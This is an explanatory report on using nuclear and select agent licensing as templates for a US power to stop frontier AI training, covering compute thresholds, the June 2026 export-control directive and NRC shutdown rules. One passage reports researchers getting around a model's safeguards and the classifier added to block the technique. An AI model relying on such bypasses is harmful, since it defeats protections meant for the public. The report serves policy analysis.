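# Nuclear and Select Agent Licensing as Models for a Federal Power to Halt AI Training

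## The missing power to halt AI training and the two laws offered as models

Federal agencies in the United States can order some dangerous private work to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials under the Atomic Energy Act, can shut down a power plant. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, can bar a laboratory from working with anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus. Such legal authority, backed by penalties for disobedience, is a stop power. No enacted federal statute gives any agency a comparable power over the training of advanced AI models. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI executives have pointed to the nuclear and pathogen laws as templates for a statute that would create one.

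### What a stop would do to a training run

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable yet built. Its developer creates it in a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips process text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

Lawmakers usually measure a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times GPT-2's total, and describes 10^26 as the level at which governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but regulators use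 it because, as Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

An agency with a stop power could refuse permission before a run begins or order the developer to halt partway. A halt is physically easy because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and can later resume from the last one with little lost work. Checkpoints also limit what a halt achieves, because the developer still has them and one from late in a run is already a working model. An order only to idle the chips leaves open whether staff may use the checkpoint, train it further in another data center or give a copy to someone else.

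Several legal terms recur in both regimes. A license is advance permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, usually with conditions attached. Registration ordinarily means only entering one's name and activity on an official list, but in the select agent program it works much like a license, because a laboratory may not hold a listed pathogen until the agency has approved its registration. An order is an agency's binding command to a particular party. Suspension withdraws a license or registration temporarily, and revocation withdraws it permanently. A stay puts an agency's order on hold during a challenge, so a company that wins a stay of its suspension may keep working.

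### The June 2026 directive

The federal government came closest to issuing a stop order for AI in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter on June 12 required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the statement. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

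Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said it was a narrow trick that exposed minor, already known software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government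 standoff*, called the situation a fragile truce.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, though never one this broad. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis, which is doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet applied it to all foreign nationals. To cover those inside the United States, it needed the doctrine of "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that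 person's home country. But Fable users send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Under its own past guidance, however, potential access to a technology is not a release of it. At least one litigant sued on June 23.

The outcome of that dispute hardly matters for training. The letter restricted access to two finished models. Even on Commerce's widest reading, its power depends on an export or a release to a foreigner, and training a model in a domestic data center with a staff of citizens and permanent residents involves neither. Export controls could still slow a training run indirectly, though that is different from ordering it to stop. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would shut out employees who are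 neither citizens nor permanent residents, and frontier developers rely on many such researchers.

The President had disclaimed any broader power ten days before the letter. Executive Order 14,409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The President thus declined to create a licensing requirement, which is weaker than the bar on mandatory licensing that Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing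 statutory authority, which is how an export-control letter could follow so soon.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) records that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest, although the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August without publishing it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. This pressure all applies to the release of models. Perez concludes that Congress has enacted no stop regime for AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no power to interrupt.

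Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think existing emergency legislation might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. They conclude that a standing system of approvals would require a new law from Congress, chiefly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political significance. A rule barring companies from training large models without permission would almost certainly qualify.

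### How Congress built the two older regimes

Congress created nuclear licensing by relaxing a ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission. Companies could work for the Commission as contractors but could not own reactors. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act to allow a private nuclear power industry, and companies could then build and run reactors if they held a license. Doing so without a license remained illegal, so an unlicensed company has no right to operate that the government must first take away.

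The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics came to see the two jobs as incompatible. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975 as an independent body, though it has recently lost some of that independence.

Pathogen regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with few restrictions and adding more. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order from a culture collection. Possessing them was not itself a crime, so prosecutors had to rely on fraud in how he placed the order. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between facilities.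 A laboratory that held a listed agent but neither sent nor received any did not have to register. The gap became clear in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and investigators had no complete register of the laboratories that kept the bacterium. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture matching authority over agents that threaten animals and plants.

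AI in late 2026 looks more like pathogen research before 2002 than like nuclear power in 1954. Companies already train frontier models lawfully without asking permission, so a licensing statute would take away a freedom they now use. The June directive is also like the 1996 law in that it controls the transfer of something dangerous but leaves the holder free to keep it and make more.

### Who proposed licensing AI training

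The nuclear comparison entered the congressional debate at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023. At that hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed, and later proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, also supported an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), addressed training more precisely, suggesting licensing or registration for the development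 of models above a capability threshold as well as for their release.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for regulating models during development as well as at release. Thieves or insiders can take a model before its release. Developers use models internally and test them with outsiders well before launch, which blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. Some models may have large effects without ever being sold. A license required only at release misses all of these cases. The paper cites experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program as precedents for requiring approval at the development stage. The program's registrants must follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspection. Anderljung and colleagues also gave warnings that later advocates have sometimes left out. They thought licensing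 was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and they worried that it could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would entrench large incumbents.

Politicians took up the idea quickly. On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a bipartisan framework for AI legislation, Inside Privacy reported. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the framework's first pillar is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

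Belfield came closer to describing an actual halt to training. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as researchers already do for certain high-risk biological experiments. Runs that failed to meet the standards "should be halted". Belfield bases the nuclear analogy on the physical requirements of frontier training, which needs huge, visible data centers and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the international nuclear control list has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to spread a run across many small sites or to reach the same capability with far less compute.

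Industry support did not last. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Altman and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in posture. Research proposals continued, and in September 2025 Mark and Scher examined a system of government approval for training, the release of weights and commercial access. Their three models were the NRC and the federal regulators of aircraft and drugs. The NRC appealed to them because it requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, and because it requires accident-prevention features. They saw AI counterparts to those features in isolating systems from outside networks and preventing the theft of weights.

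While complying with the June 2026 directive, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. That view concerns deployment, and a power over training would place greater demands on developers. None of the bills before Congress in late 2026 has yet become law.

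## What may not be done without federal permission

Nuclear law and pathogen law each start with a ban and then grant exceptions. The U.S. Code's *License required* section makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to manufacture, possess, use, import or export a "utilization or production facility" without a license from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A utilization facility is, in practice, a reactor. A production facility, such as a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, makes or separates nuclear material. A willful violation can bring ten years in prison. The NRC can therefore stop a reactor by withdrawing its license.

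Some activities cannot be licensed. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* section forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, except within the government's military program.

### Nuclear materials

The Atomic Energy Act regulates materials separately from facilities and sorts them into three classes. Special nuclear material, which can fuel a bomb or a reactor, consists of plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in fissile isotopes. Source material is unenriched uranium or thorium, including ore that contains enough of either. Byproduct material is mostly matter that became radioactive in a reactor, such as the cobalt-60 that hospitals use to treat cancer. It also includes waste from uranium mills and, since 2005, certain radium sources and isotopes made in particle accelerators.

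The restrictions vary with the hazard. Control over source material begins only when someone removes it from its place in nature, so ore in the ground needs no license. Congress also let the NRC exempt quantities it considers unimportant, such as mixtures that contain less than 0.05% uranium or thorium by weight.

A license can be specific or general. The agency issues a specific license to a named applicant after reviewing an application, and hospitals and fuel factories need this kind. A general license is a regulation that gives permission in advance to anyone who meets its conditions, usually without an application. Many owners of industrial gauges and tritium exit signs hold general licenses. The owner of a household smoke detector, which contains a tiny amount of americium, needs no license, although the company that distributes the detectors does. The NRC can therefore maintain a very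 broad ban without reviewing an application from everyone it covers.

Since 1959 the Atomic Energy Act has let the federal government hand the licensing of most radioactive materials to a state that signs an agreement and runs an adequate program. About 40 states have done so, and they issue most of the country's materials licenses. If a hospital's license had to be suspended in one of those states, the state's radiation office would normally do it. The NRC keeps authority over reactors, imports and exports, and any quantity of special nuclear material large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

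### Approving a reactor in stages

A company that wants to run a power reactor needs permission more than once. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes two routes. In the older one, under Part 50 of the NRC's rules, the company first obtains a construction permit, for which the NRC examines the site closely but requires only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company assembles the full technical case for an operating license, which it must obtain before loading any fuel.

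This sequence lets a company start building early, but the NRC may decide at the second stage that a nearly finished reactor needs extensive changes. Part 52, which the agency created in the late 1980s, settles more of the decision before construction. A combined license authorizes both construction and operation, and it lists the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria that the finished plant must satisfy. The NRC checks the plant against that list before the company may load fuel. Only Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, had used the combined route when the National Academies wrote. A vendor can also have a complete design certified once and reuse the approval at many sites. Congress has told the NRC to add a third route, better suited to newer designs, by the end of 2027.

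Research reactors need licenses too. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) explains that Congress told the NRC to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" on them that its safety and security duties allow. They must still meet the same public health and safety standards as commercial reactors, and an operator loses the lighter treatment once more than half of the reactor's annual operating costs go to producing and selling energy. Lutz and White add that when analysis alone can't establish that a design is safe, a company may build a prototype, and the NRC can attach extra conditions on its location, safety features or operation to protect people during testing.

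### The list of pathogens and toxins

Pathogen law names the agents it restricts. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of CDC's rules as of August 2026, bars anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. CDC's own list has 36 entries, including Ebola virus, ricin and the plague bacterium. Another eight, including the anthrax bacterium, threaten both people and animals, so CDC shares oversight of them with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs the Department of Agriculture's half of the program. APHIS keeps further lists for animal and plant diseases. Holders of the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, must take extra security measures.

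The statute requires a review of the lists every two years. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) sets out the criteria for its lists: how much harm the agent does, how it spreads, whether treatments or vaccines exist, and, since 2018, whether the risk justifies the damage listing would do to research. The agency may also consider other factors it finds appropriate.

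In practice a change can take much longer than two years. In March 2020 APHIS asked for comments on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, from the select agent lists. Commenters overwhelmingly agreed. APHIS formally proposed the removal in January 2024, and the revised lists took effect in January 2025, almost five years after the first notice. Until then, laboratories had to treat the three species as select agents, and at the end of 2024 they were still the agents most often registered with CDC. The program can add agents faster. CDC listed deliberately made hybrids of the original SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2 in November 2021, less than two years after the pandemic began.

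A single investigator may hold a small amount of a regulated toxin without registering, up to 1,000 milligrams for ricin, 100 milligrams for staphylococcal enterotoxins and 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin. The agencies revise these limits by rule, and an older CDC table, *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*, listed 100 milligrams for ricin and 0.5 milligrams for botulinum neurotoxin. Anyone who transfers even a small amount must document who the recipient is and why they need it, and must report suspicious activity.

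No amount of a listed virus or bacterium is exempt, because a researcher can grow a large stock from a trace. The rules also cover any amount of genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus or a working listed toxin. A laboratory can ask the program to exclude a weakened strain, and the program publishes each exclusion it grants. If anyone later manipulates the strain in a way that restores its virulence, the rules apply again.

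### Registered places, vetted people and restricted experiments

A laboratory applies by describing its building, the agents it wants, the work it plans and the people who will do it. Inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate. The certificate covers one location, named agents and specific activities for at most three years, and the laboratory may not change any of these without approval. For example, a laboratory registered to develop a test for a virus needs approval before studying how the virus spreads. According to the program's annual report for 2024, 230 organizations were registered at the end of that year. The program approved 960 amendments during the year, and 677 of them added or changed a description of the work.

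Everyone with access to select agents also needs individual approval. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group checks government records to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person", as defined in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The term includes people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, those with a dishonorable discharge, and members of terrorist organizations. It also includes citizens of countries the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are U.S. permanent residents. Approval lasts up to three years. The program defines access broadly, so a technician who could take a vial from the freezer needs approval even if the job never involves opening it.

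At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI group identified 18 restricted persons that year. Four appealed, and all lost. Refusals are few partly because a records check can't detect hostile plans in someone with a clean record. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must therefore assess each person's suitability itself, before granting access and continuously afterwards.

Some experiments require a further approval even in a registered laboratory with vetted staff. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* lists three kinds:

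- Giving a select agent resistance to a drug, where it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control.
- Making DNA with the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, one of which less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals tested. Botulinum neurotoxin is the only toxin on CDC's list that meets this definition.
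- Creating hybrids of the original SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2 that carry the first virus's virulence factors, or the reverse.

The rule bars running these experiments or possessing their products without approval, so a researcher who ran one without permission could not keep the resulting strain. In 2024 the program received two requests, both to produce recombinant versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both.

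### Exemptions and the crime of unregistered possession

The rules exempt laboratories that find a select agent while diagnosing a disease, because hospitals cannot know in advance which patient will have plague. Such a laboratory must secure the sample, report it, and in most cases transfer or destroy it within seven days of identifying the agent. The program processed 1,484 of these reports in 2024. Approved drugs and vaccines that contain a listed agent are also exempt when used as approved. In a public health emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can exempt a laboratory for 30 days and extend the exemption once.

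Unless an exemption applies, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. A restricted person who possesses one faces up to ten years. Smallpox has its own provision, which resembles the ban on atomic weapons. Nobody may make, possess or use the virus except under the authority of the Secretary, and the minimum sentence is 25 years.

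A criminal penalty helps only if the authorities learn of the offense. APHIS counted at least 100 self-reports since 2003 from organizations that had found select agents they were not registered to hold, often in samples left behind by departed staff or kept under obsolete names. An operator who wants to stay hidden will not report itself, and a city code inspector came across the unregistered laboratory in Reedley, California.

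### What an AI statute would forbid

An AI statute modeled on nuclear and select agent licensing would have to specify what no one may do or possess without federal permission. The requirement could apply to the chips, the developer, the training run or the finished model.

Chips are the closest counterpart to nuclear material, since inspectors can count them. Belfield suggests that governments make the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips conditional on following the rules for frontier training. He also describes how an auditor could check for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. But the chips used to train models are also used to run them for users and to do scientific computing, so a license requirement for holding them would cover the whole cloud industry.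 Congress would probably need something like a general license for ordinary data centers. It would have to regulate use as well as possession, as the Atomic Energy Act does, because many developers rent their chips.

Licensing the developer would resemble select agent registration, and security rules and staff vetting would fit naturally in such a license. The select agent program's broad definition of access would suit model weights well, because an engineer who could copy them is a risk whether or not the job requires it. But a statute would still have to define which companies count as frontier developers, and the definition will depend on what they train. If the license covered everything a company did, suspending it to stop one training run would also take away products already in use. Limiting the license to specific activities, as a laboratory's certificate is, would avoid that.

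The most direct way to give the government power to halt training is to require permission for the training run itself. Belfield proposes requiring approval before each run. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear plants do. In 2024 he expected only a few companies to attempt frontier runs, each once or twice a year, so the number of applications would be manageable.

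The NRC checks a finished reactor against a design that engineers analyzed beforehand, but an AI agency would have no such design for a model's abilities. A prototype license, which gives permission to proceed under extra safeguards while testing continues, is probably the better comparison. Training also has no clear point at which the danger begins, as fuel loading is for a reactor. A model gains abilities gradually, so an agency would have to choose when to require a second approval.

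A statute that regulated the finished model would cover weights however the developer obtained them, including by theft or by further training of someone else's model. Weights are more like a virus than like ricin, because one copy is enough to make any number of others. But a rule that covered only finished models would come too late to prevent a dangerous run. A statute could follow the rule on restricted experiments and forbid both an unapproved run and possession of anything that came out of it, which would settle what happens to the checkpoints after a halt.

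### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Whichever of these Congress chose, it would need a line between the frontier and everything else, and most proposals draw it by training compute. The time a run takes to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the utilization, which is the share of that speed a run achieves in practice. For 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second and used at 40%, the calculation for 10^26 operations is:

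10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A rating of 10^15 operations a second roughly fits Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia rates each Blackwell processor in its GB200 systems, common in the large data centers of 2026, at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The rating doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers can use for much of training. The table uses 40% utilization throughout, which is generous for the faster settings.

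| Chip and precision | Rated operations per second | Time for 100,000 chips to reach 10^26 | Chips needed to reach 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 29 days | about 32,000 |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 12 days | about 13,000 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 6 days | about 6,400 |

The last column matters most for a licensing agency. As chips improve, a company can reach the same threshold with a smaller and cheaper cluster, so more companies come under the rule. The agency also has less time to act. With half a million Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision, a run would reach 10^26 operations in a little over two days. A statute that required a license only after a run had crossed the threshold would give the agency almost no chance to review it, so developers would have to apply based on the compute they plan to use.

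Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, because they let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The estimate is a rough guide because it is based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well under the original threshold, and the 100,000 Blackwell chips could train it in about 35 hours. The range of estimates implies a three- to 28-fold reduction over those two years.

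These two trends call for opposite corrections. Belfield says governments intend the threshold to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models. If Congress is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall, because each year that ability takes less compute to reproduce. A single number cannot serve both purposes, so a statute that leaves the number to an agency should specify which one it is for.

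The agency would also have to revise it quickly. The *Brucella* change took 58 months from the first notice to the new list. If compute requirements halved every eight months for that long, they would fall by a factor of about 150.

Lastly, a threshold needs a counting rule. The toxin limits apply to the total that one investigator controls, so two investigators in the same building can each hold a full allowance. A developer could similarly divide a training run into stages that each fall below the threshold. Counting all the compute that went into a set of weights, including any earlier model it started from, would prevent this. That rule would miss a small model trained on a large model's answers, which can gain many of the large model's abilities with little compute of its own. Counting the large model's compute too would put thousands of harmless small models over the threshold. The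 pathogen rules handle a similar problem by listing agents by name and excluding weakened strains on application. An AI agency could likewise presume that models above the threshold need permission, but exempt those that prove harmless and designate dangerous ones below it. Developers would have less warning of a designation than of a fixed threshold, and Congress would have to grant the agency these powers in clear terms.

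## The findings and conditions that trigger a stop

The NRC and the Federal Select Agent Program need grounds to withdraw permission, but they do not have to wait for an accident. A reactor's license requires the operator to shut down when certain safety equipment stays out of service too long. Poor inspection results bring closer scrutiny and can lead to a shutdown order. Both regulators can also act if they judge that a licensee or laboratory is dangerous or has broken the rules.

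### Automatic shutdown under a reactor's license

Every power reactor's license includes technical specifications, which are detailed operating limits drawn from the plant's safety analysis. They bind the company like any other license term. For example, the NRC's license amendment for Unit 2 at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, incorporates the specifications and requires the owner to follow them in running the plant.

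eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* defines several kinds of limit. A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as coolant pressure, that protects the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. When a reactor falls below it, the operator must shut down or take a remedial step that the specifications allow, until the equipment meets the condition again. Limiting conditions cover the instruments that detect damage to the cooling system, the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, the equipment that would control an accident, and anything else that experience or risk calculations have shown to be important.

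The time allowed for repairs depends on how much backup remains. NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability* gives the general rules for the U.S. EPR, a reactor design never built in the United States. One rule covers snubbers, shock-absorbing devices that hold pipes steady in an earthquake. If failed snubbers affect only one of several redundant safety systems, the operator has up to 72 hours before it must treat the supported equipment as failing its limiting condition, or up to 12 hours if they affect more than one.

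A general clause, LCO 3.0.3, applies when the operator cannot complete the required remedy or the specifications provide none. "Action shall be initiated within 1 hour" to bring the reactor to:

- hot standby within 7 hours, with the chain reaction stopped but the plant still hot
- hot shutdown within 13 hours, at a lower temperature
- cold shutdown within 37 hours, with the cooling water below its normal boiling point.

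The operator can call off the shutdown if it fixes the fault in time. An older version of the clause that the NRC circulated in 1980 allowed only one hour to reach hot standby but the same 37 hours to reach cold shutdown.

These deadlines run even if the NRC hasn't issued an order and doesn't know about the fault. The evidence is usually a result from one of the regular safety equipment tests that the specifications require. Failing or skipping a test counts as failing the limiting condition, although an operator that discovers a missed test gets at least 24 hours to perform it. A company therefore can't keep a reactor running indefinitely by not checking its pumps. The weakness is that the company runs the tests and tracks the deadlines itself, with NRC inspectors checking its work.

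Shutting down a reactor is not always safer than running it. NRC's *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown When Equipment for Safe Shutdown Is Degraded* compared the two options when safety systems were impaired. A shutdown can interrupt the supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, just when the backup cooling is least reliable. The comparison depended on how often a shutdown would cause that interruption.

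### Rising scrutiny under the Reactor Oversight Process

Limiting conditions catch failed equipment but not a badly run company. The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process for that since 2000. *Reactor Performance* (Lochbaum, 2024) describes how the agency rates every reactor each quarter from its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit.

The current manual, NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), gives each result a color for its safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. For many equipment problems, the color reflects the estimated increase in the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000. The NRC then uses the colors to place the reactor in one of five columns.

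| Column | Results that put a reactor there | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green, or white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other white results | Extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | Broader extra inspection |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Extensive inspection and a letter recording the company's promised repairs; the NRC also considers a shutdown order |
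| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Shutdown order |

The colors almost mechanically determine which reactors go in the first four columns, but no combination of colors puts a reactor in column 5. For that, officials must conclude that they lack reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely. The manual's examples include multiple serious violations, a loss of confidence that the plant still matches its approved design, and managers who repeatedly fail to correct significant problems. A reactor would normally spend time in column 4 first, and the NRC would complete its most extensive inspection there, but the manual requires neither.

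This process is slow. Owners submit their indicators about three weeks after each quarter ends. In one of the manual's examples, inspectors identify a possible violation in March, and the NRC settles its color near the end of June. The finding then counts from January 1, but the backdating changes only the reactor's column, and the reactor may have been running all along. A finding also stays on the record until the company passes a follow-up inspection, even while the company appeals the color. Hidden problems can also go undetected in the ratings, as happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where severe corrosion went unnoticed until 2002. The manual lets the NRC act outside the columns when it can't wait.

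### Grounds for revoking a nuclear license

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the NRC revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for failure to build or operate the facility as the license requires, or for a violation of the act or an NRC regulation. The NRC may also revoke a license if it learns of any condition that "would warrant the Commission to refuse" a license on an original application. It could therefore revoke the license of a company that has broken no rule if new evidence showed that its plant was less safe than previously believed. After revoking a license, the NRC may immediately take back the company's special nuclear material.

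A violation need not be willful, but willfulness affects the procedure. An agency must ordinarily give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw a license. It can skip that step if the violation was willful or if public health or safety requires faster action. Proving willfulness requires evidence of what people knew and intended, usually from documents and interviews, and not just a failed equipment test. None of the grounds requires an accident. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty.

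### Adequate protection and the cost of safety

The NRC decides whether to refuse a license mainly by applying the act's basic safety standard. Section 182 requires the agency to ensure that nuclear activities provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and lets the agency decide what that means in practice.

The NRC tried to bring cost into that decision in 1985, when it adopted a rule on backfits, the safety changes it orders at plants that already have licenses. It would order a backfit only if the change substantially improved safety and the benefit justified the cost, unless the change was needed to meet the existing standard of adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued and argued that the NRC could never consider cost in ordering a backfit. The agency told the court that it would take cost into account whenever it considered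 raising the adequate protection standard.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it enforces that level at a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Once a plant meets the standard, the agency may order further improvements under a different section of the Atomic Energy Act, and may consider cost when it does.

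The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws as early as 1936 but put none in the Atomic Energy Act. It also relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case about a reactor under construction. The unions that brought that case feared that the government would find it hard to refuse an operating license after the company had spent so much. The Supreme Court answered that the company was building at its own risk. The D.C. Circuit also adopted the nuclear regulator's 1973 reasoning that people's need for electricity does not make a plant safer. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join this part of the opinion because he thought the parties did not dispute the basic standard.

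The court struck down the whole rule. According to the NRC, the 1988 replacement rule excludes cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection". The same court upheld the new rule in 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The ruling still leaves the NRC some discretion. The judges stressed that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and the NRC decides how much risk is acceptable. It can't use cost to justify letting a plant run without adequate protection, but officials who worry about cost have some room to find the protection adequate.

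### Grounds for suspending a laboratory

Section 8 of the select agent regulations gives the government similarly broad discretion. The plant-disease version, eCFR's *§ 331.8 Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, lets the agency suspend or revoke a registration if the laboratory, its owner or its responsible official, who oversees compliance, is a restricted person. The agency can also act if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects any of them of a terrorism offense, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being a foreign agent. This ground requires no criminal charge or conviction. The remaining grounds are failure to meet the regulations and a determination that the action is necessary to protect plant health. The human-health version, FindLaw's *§ 42.73.8 Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, refers to public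 health and safety instead of plant health.

Read literally, these grounds would let officials suspend a laboratory over a clerical error. In an internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, the agency found its enforcement options hard to match to the range of problems that inspectors found, and it recommended scoring findings by severity. The program now does this. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* describes responses of increasing force:

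- An immediate action order can halt one activity, researcher or room. A laboratory without the inward airflow that its safety level requires might receive one.
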